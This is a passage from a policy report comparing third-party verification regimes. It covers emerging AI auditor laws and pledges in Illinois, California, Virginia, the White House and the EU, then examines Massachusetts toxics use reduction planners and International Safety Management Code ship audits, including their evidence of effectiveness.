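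The work is closer to model evaluation than to a compliance audit. SB 813 defines these organizations as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits compliance with state law, but it does not require them to conduct compliance audits in order to register. The definitions do not fit together well, but the purpose is reasonably clear. A laboratory that is good at testing models for dangerous abilities can apply even if it never checks a company's paperwork.

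The process is a form of accreditation in which an applicant must show its qualifications and set out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess risk, whether it has enough technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from the control of the companies it assesses. Grounds for suspension include misrepresentation, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity.

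The company being assessed can pay the organization at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. But fees are only part of the cost of testing an advanced model. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reproduced on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, reports that the evaluator METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI's July 2026 Hugging Face incident. SB 813 does not address whether such free access compromises an organization's independence, so the agency may have to do so in its criteria.

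#### What the legislature removed

Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill once made certification by a state-approved private body an affirmative defense, so a developer sued over harm from a certified model could have used the certificate to defeat the claim. A later version offered a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could overcome with evidence. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the act is relevant in such a lawsuit but not conclusive.

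According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2026 version of the bill would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, and its definition of an audit included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the instructions to write minimum and advanced standards. BSA, a software industry trade group, welcomed both changes but argued that it was still premature for one state to create its own framework for verification organizations.

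California will set criteria for who can assess a model without deciding how safe a model has to be. Two designated organizations could test the same model by different methods and reach different conclusions, and the law gives no way to decide which is right. The agency must convene working groups on standards, with safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. The working groups may lead to some common methods.

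Each designated organization must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance, its funding and the information in its application. These reports will help the state supervise the assessors, but they do not have to include findings about any company, so they will not show whether developers are managing their risks.

#### Why no California developer has to use them

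SB 813 does not require anyone to engage a verification organization or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". AB 1405 does not require audits either, and SB 53 still requires large developers only to describe how they use third parties.

The demand for these auditors may come largely from Illinois. Major developers that sell their models nationally will probably have to comply with SB 315, and they will need to show that their auditor is competent. A California designation would be useful evidence of an auditor's technical expertise, but less useful as evidence of skill at tracing a company's records. Developers will probably have to choose their first Illinois auditors before California has designated anyone, because California's criteria are due on the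 day Illinois's audit duty begins and California's registry may not open until a year later.

### A study in Virginia and a pledge at the White House

Virginia's HB 797 commissioned a study of licensing, an option that Illinois and California left aside. Illinois relies on the developer to pick a competent auditor, and California will register anyone who files the required information. Virginia's study neither requires developers to have audits nor qualifies anyone to perform them, so most of the questions about a checker remain open there.

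The White House accord sets the earliest deadline of these laws and agreements. Six companies pledged under it to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, a full year before the Illinois duty begins. The pledge covers only hiring, so a company could keep it by signing a contract on that date and starting the audit months later.

The accord does not define what the audit must examine, so a company that hired someone for a plan review, a compliance audit or a model evaluation could fairly say it had kept its word. It also does not specify what makes an auditor qualified or independent, or who will read the findings. These gaps will make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the companies have kept their promise. The contracts could still give Illinois's auditors some working examples before 2028 if the companies publish the contracts' scope.

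### The ASSURE Act

California legislators introduced the ASSURE Act, AB 1, on December 7, 2026. The bill would have the state assign evaluators to work inside AI companies. California's constitution generally bars the legislature from acting on a bill for 30 days after its introduction, so the first hearing is unlikely before January 2027.

If the state assigned evaluators, companies would lose the choice of checker that they keep under SB 315, SB 813 and AB 1405. An evaluator who does not depend on the developer for next year's contract has less reason to overlook a problem. An evaluator embedded in the company could also see a safety test being postponed and ask why, while an annual auditor has to reconstruct decisions from records. However, evaluators who spend months among a developer's staff may come to see its problems as the staff do. The state would also have to compete with developers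 to hire people with the necessary expertise.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside test if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, adequate information security and a commitment to protect confidential information. Because these terms call for evaluating models, an outside test under the code would not establish whether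 the developer had followed its own framework.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Must a developer use an outside checker? | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin January 1, 2028 | Yes, every year | Demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer; no license or registration |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registry due by January 1, 2029 | No | Registration, independence from the company and a competent team |
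| California SB 813 | Law; criteria for designation due by January 1, 2028 | No | State designation, for organizations that apply |
| Virginia HB 797 | Study of licensing commissioned | No | Nothing yet |
| White House accord | Pledge, due by December 31, 2026 | Six companies promised to hire one | Undefined, beyond being external |
| California ASSURE Act (AB 1) | Bill, introduced December 7, 2026 | It would embed evaluators in AI companies | Assignment by the state |
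| EU code of practice | Voluntary code, published July 2025 | Signatories only, with two exceptions | Relevant expertise, information security and confidentiality |

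## How does Massachusetts certify toxics planners, and did it help?

Massachusetts requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, and a state-certified planner must sign each plan. Factories' reported releases fell by about 90% between 1990 and 2005. A study of several states found that releases fell faster at plants legally required to plan than at plants that weren't. None of the main evaluations measures how much the planners contributed.

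### Who must plan

Industry representatives and environmental advocates worked out the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 (TURA) together, according to *TUR Planning and TUR Planners* (2021), a background paper from the state agencies that run the program. They chose to require planning instead of banning or restricting particular chemicals. They expected that companies required to study their own chemical use would find affordable ways to reduce it and do so voluntarily.

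The act covers facilities with at least ten full-time employees, mostly in manufacturing but also in fields such as utilities and wholesaling. The Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection (MassDEP) sets the thresholds in *310 CMR 50.00*, its regulation for carrying out the act. A plant must normally plan if it makes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year or processes that much into products. The threshold is 10,000 pounds for other uses, such as cleaning, and 1,000 pounds or less for a "higher hazard substance". The state's list had 1,422 substances in 2008, but companies reported using only 147 of them, according to Massey's *Program assessment at the 20 year mark* (2011).

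Each of these plants must report its chemical use every year, pay a fee, and complete a plan by July 1 of every even-numbered year. A plant that files its first report in an even-numbered year doesn't have to complete a plan until the next even-numbered year.

The act defines "toxics use reduction" narrowly, as a change to a plant's own production that reduces its use of a toxic chemical, or the toxic byproduct it generates, per unit of product. The plant can switch to a safer input, reformulate the product, redesign or modernize its equipment, improve operation and maintenance, or recycle the chemical within the process. Incinerating waste, treating it at the end of the pipe, or sending it elsewhere for recycling does not count. Neither does a change that shifts the risk, for example from a river to the workers.

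### What a plan contains

Six months before the deadline, the company must tell all its employees which chemicals and processes the plan will cover and ask for their suggestions. It then describes each process that uses a listed chemical. The plan must include a diagram of where the chemical enters and leaves, and state how much the process uses in total and per unit of product, why the process needs it, and what it costs per year. The company must count the purchase price and, where relevant, disposal, protective equipment, insurance, possible legal liability and sales lost to competing non-toxic products.

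The company must consider every type of reduction technique in the act, list the options it finds, and assess whether each is technically and economically feasible. It can stop assessing an option that is clearly infeasible or unlikely to reduce anything. The plan gives the expected costs, savings, reductions and schedule for each option the company adopts, and the reason for declining each of the others.

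The company need not adopt any of the options in its plan, and it can judge economic feasibility by its ordinary business practice. For example, if it normally expects investments to pay back within three years, it can apply the same test here. The strongest requirement to follow the plan is that every two years the company must update it and explain any failure to carry out an adopted option or keep to the schedule.

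The company keeps the full plan at the plant and sends the state only a summary, with the planner's signed certification, the expected change in pounds of each chemical used and generated as byproduct, and lists of the techniques the company considered and selected. The summary does not have to explain why the company declined an option.

### How someone becomes a planner

MassDEP certifies planners. Applicants need seven years of work in a relevant field, such as engineering, environmental compliance, accounting or law. A degree can replace up to five of those years. Applicants must then either pass an exam or show practical experience.

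Applicants who choose the exam must first take a course from the Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI) at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. TURI's *TUR Planning* lists the course at 48 hours, though the state's 2021 paper gave 40. Applicants who rely on experience do not have to take the exam, but they need two years of full-time work in toxics use reduction, which can fall within the seven. The course counts for six months of the two years.

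General practice planners can sign plans for any facility, and many work as consultants. Limited practice planners can sign only for facilities that their own employer owns or operates. Planners must pass an exam to qualify for general practice. Those who qualify by experience must also show at least a year of work related to the operations of the plant whose plans they will sign, so the state in effect accepts knowledge of one plant in place of an exam. Under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Section 50.55*, a contractor's client is not an employer, so a consultant cannot use the easier limited practice certificate to sign clients' plans.

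| | General practice | Limited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Whose plans the planner can sign | Any facility's | The employer's only |
| Route to certification | Course and exam | Course and exam, or two years' experience |
| Credits for first renewal | 30 | 24 |
| Credits for later renewals | 24 | 20 |
| Fee to certify, then to renew | $500, then $250 | $100, then $75 |
| Active planners in 2021 | 115 | 63 |

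The current fees come from MassDEP's *Instructions for Certification and Recertification General Practice Toxics Use Reduction Planner* (2025) and its equivalent for limited practice planners.

Under either route, applicants must be able to judge someone else's analysis. *Section 50.51* of the Code of Massachusetts Regulations lists the skills that MassDEP may look for. These include judging whether a process diagram matches what happens on the factory floor, whether the company has properly assessed costs and feasibility, and how a change would affect workers, emissions and compliance with other laws.

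Certification lasts two years. An hour of approved training normally earns one credit, and a one-day TURA conference earns 12, so a planner can meet most of the renewal requirements by attending one conference a year. Planners can also earn some credits by teaching, publishing or sitting on government advisory committees.

*Section 12* (2021) of the Massachusetts General Laws lets MassDEP suspend or revoke a planner's certificate for fraud, gross negligence in certifying plans, or "other good cause". The regulation adds unethical conduct and failure to meet the renewal requirements as grounds. MassDEP can bar a planner from reapplying for up to three years, or order a remedial course instead. Planners who lose their certificates can appeal.

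### What the signature means

Under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Section 50.42*, the planner signs a statement that begins "Based on my independent professional judgment". The planner certifies, under penalty of law, that they are familiar with the plan, that it meets the regulation's requirements, and that it shows "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate options.

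A senior manager signs a separate statement that, after asking the people who prepared the plan, they believe its information is true, accurate and complete. This makes the manager responsible for the facts and leaves the planner responsible for the quality of the planning. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Section 50.56* still requires planners to make a reasonable effort to obtain the information they need for their judgment, and to keep, for at least five years, records of how they reviewed the plan.

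The planner therefore reviews the plan. The signature does not certify that the company will adopt any option, that it carried out its last plan, or that the plant is safe. A planner can properly sign a plan that rejects every option, provided the company looked for options and assessed them seriously.

"Independent" refers to the planner's judgment, and the rules do not require planners to be independent of the company. A limited practice planner is an employee, and a planner of either type can help write the plan and then certify it. In both cases the company pays the person whose signature it needs. Planners must tell the client or employer, but not the state, about any financial interest in equipment or techniques that the plan evaluates and any ties to the company's direct competitors. This protects the company from a biased consultant more than it protects the public from a lenient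 one.

"Good faith" is also hard to define. In its training slides, *TUR Plans* (2013), MassDEP links it to standard engineering and accounting practice and tells planners to check whether the previous plan's data and assumptions still hold. In 2020, the state's agencies asked an advisory committee to suggest examples of a good faith effort.

### A plant with one solvent

A hypothetical plant with 40 employees washes 200,000 metal parts a year in a listed solvent. It buys 20,000 pounds of solvent a year, twice the threshold for cleaning. About 12,000 pounds evaporate, and a contractor takes away the other 8,000 as dirty solvent. The plant's next plan is due on July 1, 2026, so managers ask employees for ideas at the start of January. A machine operator replies that people leave the tank open between batches.

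The plant's environmental manager drafts a plan with four options:

- An automatic cover for the tank would cost $2,000 and save 3,000 pounds of solvent a year, worth $4,500.
- A sealed washing machine would cost $90,000 and save 10,000 pounds a year, worth $15,000.
- Washing with water and detergent would eliminate the solvent. The draft rejects this as "too expensive" and gives no figures.
- A carbon filter on the exhaust would catch solvent vapor before it left the building.

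The company hires a general practice planner, who takes the process diagram onto the factory floor. The diagram shows only the dirty solvent leaving the plant, which accounts for 8,000 of the 20,000 pounds. The planner asks the manager to add the vapor and points out that the filter is end-of-pipe treatment, so the company can buy it but cannot count it as toxics use reduction.

The draft does not say what the solvent costs the company. The manager adds up $30,000 for purchases, $8,000 for disposal, and $12,000 for labor, permits and protective equipment, for a total of $50,000 a year, or 25 cents a part. The planner then asks for the reasoning behind "too expensive". The manager tests water-based washing, but the parts rust and the plant's largest customer refuses to accept them. The plan now gives that as the reason for rejecting water-based washing.

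The company adopts the cover but rejects the sealed machine, because the machine would take six years to pay for itself and the company funds only projects that pay back within three. The planner can still sign the plan, even if the planner thinks the machine is a good investment, because the company has applied its usual test. If the company had recently bought other equipment with a six-year payback, the planner would have reason to question whether it had assessed the machine in good faith.

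The planner and a senior manager sign the plan, and the state receives a summary that forecasts a reduction of 3,000 pounds, or 15%. A neighbor who reads the summary can learn that the company considered and rejected water-based washing, but may not learn about the rust. If the tank still has no cover in 2028, the company's next update must explain why.

### Who can check the plan

The company must show MassDEP the full plan and its supporting documents on request. Inspectors can enter the premises at reasonable times without a warrant and copy any records that the regulation requires. At the plant with the solvent, an inspector could ask for the purchase records behind the 20,000-pound figure.

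Residents have fewer rights of access but can trigger a check. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 18* lets them read companies' annual reports and plan summaries, except for trade secrets. Any ten residents living within ten miles of a plant can petition MassDEP to examine the full plan and its supporting data. MassDEP must then tell them in writing whether the plan meets the legal standards. Any ten residents of the state can also sue a company that violates the act, after giving 60 days' notice, unless MassDEP is already pursuing the case.

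Most official checks are fairly shallow. Inspectors use a checklist to see whether the plan is at the plant and has all the required parts (TURA Program, 2020). Only some also assess its quality. MassDEP inspected 66 reporting facilities in fiscal year 2018, and 433 companies filed in 2017. At that rate, a typical plant would be inspected about once every six or seven years. Between January 2010 and December 2020, MassDEP took 174 enforcement actions against facilities under the act, 29 of which carried penalties.

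MassDEP learns more from desk audits, in which it asks companies to send in their full plans. In fiscal year 2019, it reviewed 12 plans. Seven had no cost analysis, and four, possibly including some of those seven, had incomplete economic evaluations. One plan had no schedule for the options the company had adopted, and one was so disorganized that the reviewers called it "shoe box style". MassDEP chose the plans using factors such as the company's enforcement history and the planner's qualifications and workload, not at random, so the results may overstate how common such problems are. Even so, planners should not have signed the seven plans that had no cost analysis.

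Two of the 12 companies and two planners received notices of noncompliance, MassDEP's usual first step, which carries no fine. The agencies describe enforcement against planners as "rare" and have mostly responded to weak plans with more training. Planners have asked for a "level playing field" where every company and planner meets the requirements.

In June 2020, the Office of the State Auditor criticized a different part of the system, finding that MassDEP had no written procedures for ensuring that every company filed its reports and plan summaries. The lapses it identified were small. Two summaries were incomplete, which MassDEP blamed on a software error, and two companies had stopped filing without a confirmed reason. An earlier amnesty had revealed more lapses, with 122 facilities coming forward between 2014 and 2016 to correct missed reports or plans.

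### Did planning reduce pollution?

Massey reports that, after adjustment for changes in production, statewide use of toxic chemicals fell by 40% and releases at the plants by 91% from 1990 to 2005. These figures cover only the industries and chemicals that were subject to the act throughout the period. On the same basis, use fell by 20% and releases by 52% between 2000 and 2008.

The figures have no comparison group, however, and companies had other reasons to cut back. Several plants removed lead from their products because the European Union had restricted it in electronics. Others benefited from technology that became available in the late 1990s, such as sealed degreasing machines. The state also offered technical help, and its own assistance office found in 2006 that companies reduced their toxics use by an average of 9% more after an advisory visit than before. Massachusetts's results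 therefore reflect planning, reporting, fees and advice, as well as outside pressures.

The data also leave out small facilities, some industries and amounts below the reporting thresholds, according to MassDEP's *2020 Toxics Use Reduction Information Release*. If a plant cuts its use of a cleaning solvent from 11,000 pounds to 9,000, it may no longer have to report the solvent. The statewide total could then fall by 11,000 pounds, although the plant cut its use by only 2,000.

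*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides better evidence, from planning laws in several states. Bennear asked whether manufacturing plants under these laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants, did more to prevent pollution, or reported fewer chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of industrial releases. Plants under the laws had larger decreases in total pounds released and were more likely to practice source reduction (preventing waste before it arises).

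*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* uses differences in when states adopted pollution prevention programs and what form they took. It too finds strong evidence that such programs can affect toxic releases. It also finds a significant effect from the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, which suggests that some of the decline in Massachusetts might have happened without the state's own law.

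Both studies measure releases, while the Massachusetts act is mainly about use. A plant can cut its releases with better filters and still use as much solvent, although Bennear's finding on source reduction suggests that filters don't fully explain the reductions. Companies also report their own releases. A related version of *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. Total pounds are also a crude measure of danger, because a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a carcinogen.

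Despite these limits, the two studies make it likely that planning programs reduced pollution. They cover such programs in general, so they cannot show how much Massachusetts gained from its own program or from requiring a certified planner's signature.

### What companies said about planning

TURI has twice hired the consulting firm Abt Associates to survey companies about the Massachusetts program. *Survey Evaluation of the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Program* (1997) presents the first survey. A wider evaluation completed that year concluded that the program had reduced toxics use and given companies opportunities to save money. Cost savings were the most common benefit of reduction projects, cited by 67% of respondents, and 66% cited better worker health and safety.

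For the later assessment, Abt surveyed all 561 facilities in 2008 that had filed a report for 2006. It received 196 replies (35%) and interviewed 18 respondents by telephone. This time, 41% of facilities cited financial savings and 51% cited worker health and safety. The most common benefit, cited by 55%, was greater attention from managers to environmental practices. Massey thinks the lower figures are consistent with companies having made the easiest and most profitable changes early.

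The obstacles to projects that facilities named included technical problems (62%), cost (55%), worries about product quality (49%) and customers' requirements (45%). Abt also asked 36 general practice planners separate questions, and 28% said managers gave reduction projects a low priority, compared with only 9% of facilities. The planners may have been thinking of different companies, but consultants may also speak more frankly about their clients' managers than employees do about their own.

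Both surveys are open to bias in the program's favor. Companies that valued the program had more reason to reply, and TURI, which paid for the surveys and employed Massey, helps run it. Respondents also answered from memory, and Massey acknowledges that many knew little about costs or savings from earlier years. The surveys are useful for learning how planning helped particular companies, but they are weak evidence of how much pollution it prevented.

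### Fading returns and the 2006 amendments

Planning seems to become less useful with repetition. In the later survey, 70% of respondents said they "always" or "usually" found new options when they wrote their first plan. That fell to 36% for the second plan, according to the state's 2021 paper, and for later plans only 4% said "usually" and 23% "sometimes". Massey's article describes the same survey more favorably, reporting that nearly all respondents sometimes found useful options in later rounds. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but both show a decline.

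Massey's review of earlier research cites a similar prediction by O'Rourke and Lee (2004), who expected the program to plateau once willing companies had made their improvements and the rest were filing plans without acting on them. They suggested comparing companies publicly and giving residents more power to pressure those that lagged. Other critics argued that Massachusetts had made too little progress on the most toxic chemicals, or that the act missed small companies that together might use significant amounts of toxic chemicals.

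The legislature responded to some of these concerns in 2006. It allowed the state to designate higher hazard substances, whose lower threshold brought smaller users into the program. It also gave experienced companies alternatives to repeated toxics planning. After one plan and two updates, a company can use every other planning round to write a plan for conserving energy, water or other resources. It can instead adopt an environmental management system, a set of procedures for handling environmental matters in daily operations.

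A company that chooses the management system must have it audited at least every two years, though the auditor can be an employee who is not responsible for running it. A senior manager must also certify that the company is putting the required elements into practice, which nobody has to certify for an ordinary toxics plan.

It is unclear whether these alternatives have made planning more useful. The most recent assessment listed in TURI's *Program Assessments* is the 2009 one on which Massey's article is based, and its survey covered planning before the changes took effect.

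### Did the planners make a difference?

Massey suggested that a future study could examine the planners' role and whether certifying them had contributed to the program's success. The existing evidence is mostly about how planners work, which it suggests varies a great deal. Campbell and Levenstein (2001), whose study Massey summarizes, interviewed planners and found that some led real changes inside their companies while others resisted genuine toxics use reduction. Campbell and Levenstein attributed these differences to uneven effort by companies and the state's failure to set clear quality standards for plans.

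State staff found similar evidence in 2019, when they met a small group of planners and then telephoned 20 limited practice planners. Some of these planners treated the work as a formality and finished in a few days, while others spent months on it and brought in colleagues from across the company. More than half of the limited practice planners did not use the state's planning guidance. General practice planners often did, perhaps only because they write plans for many different plants.

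These studies do not distinguish between the ways planners could have helped. A planner might improve a plan by refusing to sign a poor draft or by bringing in ideas from other plants. The training may matter more than the signature, since TURI reports that more than 1,000 people have qualified as planners, and many of them presumably used the training in other work. Companies might also have found most of the same savings if the law had required them to plan but not to use a certified planner.

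The state already has some of the data for a test. Every plan summary includes the planner's certification, and every company reports its chemical use each year. Researchers could compare plants that used consultants with similar plants that used their own employees, or track a plant's results before and after it changed planners. Comparing Massachusetts with states that require plans but no certified signature would come closer to measuring the effect of certification itself.

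## How are ships' safety systems audited, and do the audits work?

Auditors of ships' safety management systems review a company's plan and check whether the company and its crews follow it, whereas a Massachusetts factory decides for itself whether to act on the plan a planner has signed. A shipping company that fails badly enough can no longer operate its ships. Most of these auditors work for private organizations that governments authorize and shipowners pay. The auditors find many problems, but some seem far stricter than others, and they appear to miss faults that later contribute to accidents.

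### Two certificates

In the late 1980s, accident investigations exposed serious errors by shipping company managers. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, responded by adopting the International Safety Management (ISM) Code in 1993. The Code became mandatory for certain types of ship in July 1998, and for other cargo ships and mobile drilling units of at least 500 gross tonnage in July 2002. It is a form of management-based regulation, in which each company writes its own procedures to meet general requirements.

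The Code, as published on the German flag administration's website, Deutsche Flagge, places duties on the company that has taken responsibility for operating the ship, which may be a hired manager instead of the owner. The company must assess the risks it has identified to its ships, its people and the environment, and write procedures for important work on board, maintenance and emergencies. It must appoint a "designated person" ashore who monitors each ship's safety and has direct access to top management. It must also give the ship's master overriding authority on safety and pollution. The company must audit itself at least once a year, on board and ashore.

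Outside auditors then decide whether the company and its ships qualify for two linked certificates.

| | Document of Compliance | Safety Management Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The company | Each ship |
| What it is evidence of | The company is capable of complying with the Code, for the types of ship listed | The company and the ship's officers work according to the approved system |
| Longest validity | Five years | Five years |
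| Outside audits during that time | One every year | At least one, normally between the second and third anniversaries |
| Interim version | Up to 12 months, for a new company or a new type of ship | Up to 6 months, for a new ship, operator or flag, with up to 6 more in special cases |
| If withdrawn | All the company's ships lose their certificates | Only that ship loses its certificate |

Interim certificates exist because an auditor cannot check how well people follow a system that the company has only just introduced. An interim audit therefore mainly checks whether the company has a suitable system and a plan for putting it into practice. To get full certificates, the company must show that the system has worked for at least three months, ashore and on board, and produce records of its own internal audits.

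### Who does the auditing

The flag state, the country that registers the ship, is responsible for the audits. It can do them itself or authorize a recognized organization, usually a classification society, to audit and issue certificates on its behalf. Classification societies are private bodies that set technical standards for ships and survey them against those standards. Most flag states delegate. An official of one large registry, interviewed for IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), said a government office could never keep up with the number of audits on its fleet each day. Britain chose to keep direct responsibility for its audits. A flag state that delegates still has to make sure the organization does the work properly.

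IMO's *2023 Guidelines on Implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code*, which governments adopted as resolution A.1188(33), set out the qualifications auditors should have. Candidates need at least five years' experience in the technical or operational side of safety management. They also need either a qualification in engineering or physical science from a program of at least two years, or a nautical qualification and time at sea as a certified officer. They train in auditing methods, the Code, other maritime rules and basic shipboard operations, including emergencies. Before working alone, they must complete at least four full audits under experienced auditors, including one of a company and one of a ship. Members of an audit team can pool some of the required competence.

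The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) adds its own procedures, including PR 9, which governs the audits. Luxembourg's maritime authority, the Commissariat aux affaires maritimes, circulated a copy to its shipowners as *IACS PR 9* (2018). PR 9 requires each classification society to train auditors in theory and supervised practice, following a companion procedure, PR 10, and to record each trainee's progress. The society must also match the auditor's experience to the size and complexity of the company or ship.

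Both the IMO guidelines and PR 9 require the people who advise companies on their safety systems to be independent of the people who certify those systems, but neither prohibits one classification society from doing both through different employees. A port official interviewed for the IMO study said that a ship's classification society has often helped to develop the system it later audits, and may find it hard to say that the system is bad.

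### What an auditor does

The auditor starts with a plan review, reading the company's safety manual to decide whether the system is adequate to meet the Code's requirements. If it isn't, the audit has to wait until the company corrects it. The auditor also reads the company's accident reports, port inspection reports and similar records to decide where to look more closely.

In the compliance audit that follows, the auditor interviews staff and crew, examines records, and observes the ship and the work on board. Routine audits must cover every element of the Code, but auditors can only sample the evidence for each one. PR 9 therefore cautions that an audit without findings does not prove that there were no problems.

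The IMO guidelines also discourage flag states from adding detailed audit criteria of their own, because companies might then adopt ready-made solutions that suit them poorly. The guidelines acknowledge that auditors can check whether a system complies with the Code, but not whether it achieves the Code's general safety objectives.

Auditors sort their findings into three grades. An observation may point to a weakness that could become a problem later. A non-conformity is a failure to meet a specific requirement. A major non-conformity is either a deviation that seriously threatens people, the ship or the environment and needs immediate correction, or a failure to carry out one of the Code's requirements effectively and systematically.

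The company receives the audit report. PR 9 requires auditors to treat the documents as confidential and to report major non-conformities, but not ordinary ones, to the flag state. An outsider can usually learn that a ship has a certificate, but not what the auditor found.

### One finding, from discovery to correction

Suppose an auditor boards a cargo ship for its intermediate audit. The company's procedures require the crew to start the emergency fire pump every week, and the log has a signature for each of the past 16 weeks. The auditor asks to see the pump running, and it won't start. An engineer admits that nobody has tested the pump or the emergency generator for four months.

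The broken pump is a technical fault, and the auditor must confirm that the company has reported it to the classification society or the flag state and is dealing with it. The auditor must also decide whether the fault is part of a wider problem. A single missed test might be an ordinary non-conformity. Here, four months of false entries for two pieces of emergency equipment suggest that the company does not follow the Code's maintenance requirements systematically, so the auditor records a major non-conformity.

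From this point, PR 9 leaves little room for discretion:

1. The auditor informs the company and reports the finding to the ship's flag state. If another recognized organization issued the company's Document of Compliance, that organization hears about it too.

2. The ship cannot sail until the auditor downgrades the finding, and the auditor can do so only after seeing that the crew has removed the serious danger. In this case, the crew repairs the pump and starts both machines while the auditor watches. The flag state must receive a report even if the crew fixes everything before the audit ends.

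3. The company agrees to a plan for correcting the underlying cause within three months. It might retrain the engineers and have the designated person make unannounced checks of the logs.

4. An auditor returns to the ship within that time to see whether the changes have worked. The auditor can also require an extra audit of the company's offices, where someone should have noticed 16 identical entries.

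If the company does not carry out the plan, the ship can lose its certificate. It cannot get an interim one and must pass a new initial audit, and the replacement certificate expires on the date the old one would have. If the fault lies with the company as a whole and it loses its Document of Compliance, all its ships lose their certificates. To be certified again, the company must pass an initial audit of its own, and auditors must then examine a representative sample of its ships, including at least one of each type.

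An ordinary non-conformity is much less disruptive. The company agrees to a schedule for correcting it within three months, and the auditor can issue or renew the certificate in the meantime. The auditor's choice between "major" and "ordinary" can therefore determine whether a ship leaves port on time, and the auditor works for an organization that the shipowner pays.

### A second check in port

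Governments also inspect foreign ships that visit their ports, a practice called port state control, and their officers can order repairs or detain a ship. These officers did not issue the ship's certificates and the owner did not choose them, so they have less reason to defend an earlier audit. If a port officer sees evidence of a major non-conformity and the recognized organization's auditor disagrees, under PR 9 the port officer decides what happens next. The auditor can only explain the disagreement in writing and inform the flag state.

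The Tokyo Memorandum of Understanding coordinates these inspections for 22 authorities in the Asia-Pacific region. In 2023, they inspected 18,298 of the 27,544 ships that called at the region's ports. According to the IMO study, about 4% of that year's inspections found faults in safety management, and officers detained more than a third of the ships with these faults. From 2013 to 2023, 39% of all detentions involved such faults.

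The number of inspections that found safety management faults fell by half over the decade, from 2,329 to 1,190, while the share of those inspections that led to detention rose from 25% to 38%. Safety management may have improved, or officers may have begun to record only more serious failures. But some shipping companies told interviewers that officers increasingly label ordinary defects as safety management failures.

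Port inspections are brief. One officer said that inspectors were "scratching the surface" because the crew is tired, the ship may sail in six hours, and there is often time only to read the records. Corrections are also hard to confirm, since an officer can watch a repaired lifeboat engine start but must largely trust that a company has fixed its management problems. Interviewees also complained that standards differed between countries and between individual officers, and one group reported bribery in some ports. According to the IMO study's summary, Xiao and colleagues (2020) analyzed 125,259 inspections and also found differences between countries, but concluded that port state control still improves safety.

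Some customers run a third check. Oil companies developed their own safety standards for the tankers they charter, partly because they lacked confidence in ISM certification.

### What the IMO's study found

The IMO's secretariat commissioned the study from four outside experts, led by Michelle Grech of the Australian Maritime Safety Authority. The panel reviewed earlier research and interviewed 30 representatives of flag states, port authorities, shipping companies, seafarers and other groups. It analyzed port inspections from 2013 to 2023, audit results from 2019 to 2023, and 65 accident investigation reports. An online survey drew responses from 1,501 seafarers, 273 of whom answered a question about what to improve in the Code.

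Most groups of interviewees believed that the Code had raised safety standards, and several credited it with making managers ashore take more responsibility for what happens on board. This effect is harder to find in accident figures. About 200 ships of over 100 gross tonnage were lost each year three decades ago, compared with 26 in 2023, but reports of serious casualties rose by 6% between 2014 and 2023. Neither count adjusts for the size of the fleet, and many other things changed in those years. The panel noted that most studies of the Code's specific benefits had been inconclusive.

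#### Uneven audits

Auditors do find faults. At three recognized organizations and in one flag state's fleet, auditors found at least one non-conformity in roughly 20% to 30% of audits. The figure was about 9% at a fourth organization and between 45% and 50% at a fifth. Different fleets may explain some of this gap, but the panel could not test that because most of the audit data lacked the ship identification numbers needed to link the datasets. Still, a fivefold difference between organizations applying the same Code is hard to attribute to the ships alone, and interviewees also described large differences between auditors. One company said that its ships and offices had passed flag state audits without a finding, and that a port inspector or an oil company then found 20 faults within weeks.

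Auditors were better at finding some kinds of fault than others. About a third of the non-conformities found on ships concerned maintenance. Only about 2% concerned the master's authority, although seafarers and interviewees described companies overriding masters for commercial reasons. Auditors can see a rusty valve, but they are rarely present when someone in the office tells a master to keep to the schedule.

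#### Accidents that an audit might have prevented

In 53 of the 65 accident reports, the safety management system was a contributing factor. In 37 cases, the panel's analysts judged that an earlier inspection could have identified the failing, and in another 13 they answered "maybe" or "probably". Together, these cases make up 77% of the reports.

This figure is the study's most striking evidence about audits. It makes it plausible that audits miss dangerous faults, but it is not an estimate of how many accidents better audits would prevent. The panel found nearly all the reports by searching for ones that mentioned safety management, so they cannot show how often it contributes to accidents in general. The analysts also knew what had gone wrong, and it is much easier to spot the one procedure that mattered after a fire than to pick it out of a whole manual beforehand. Some failings may also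 have developed after the last audit.

#### Time, money and oversight

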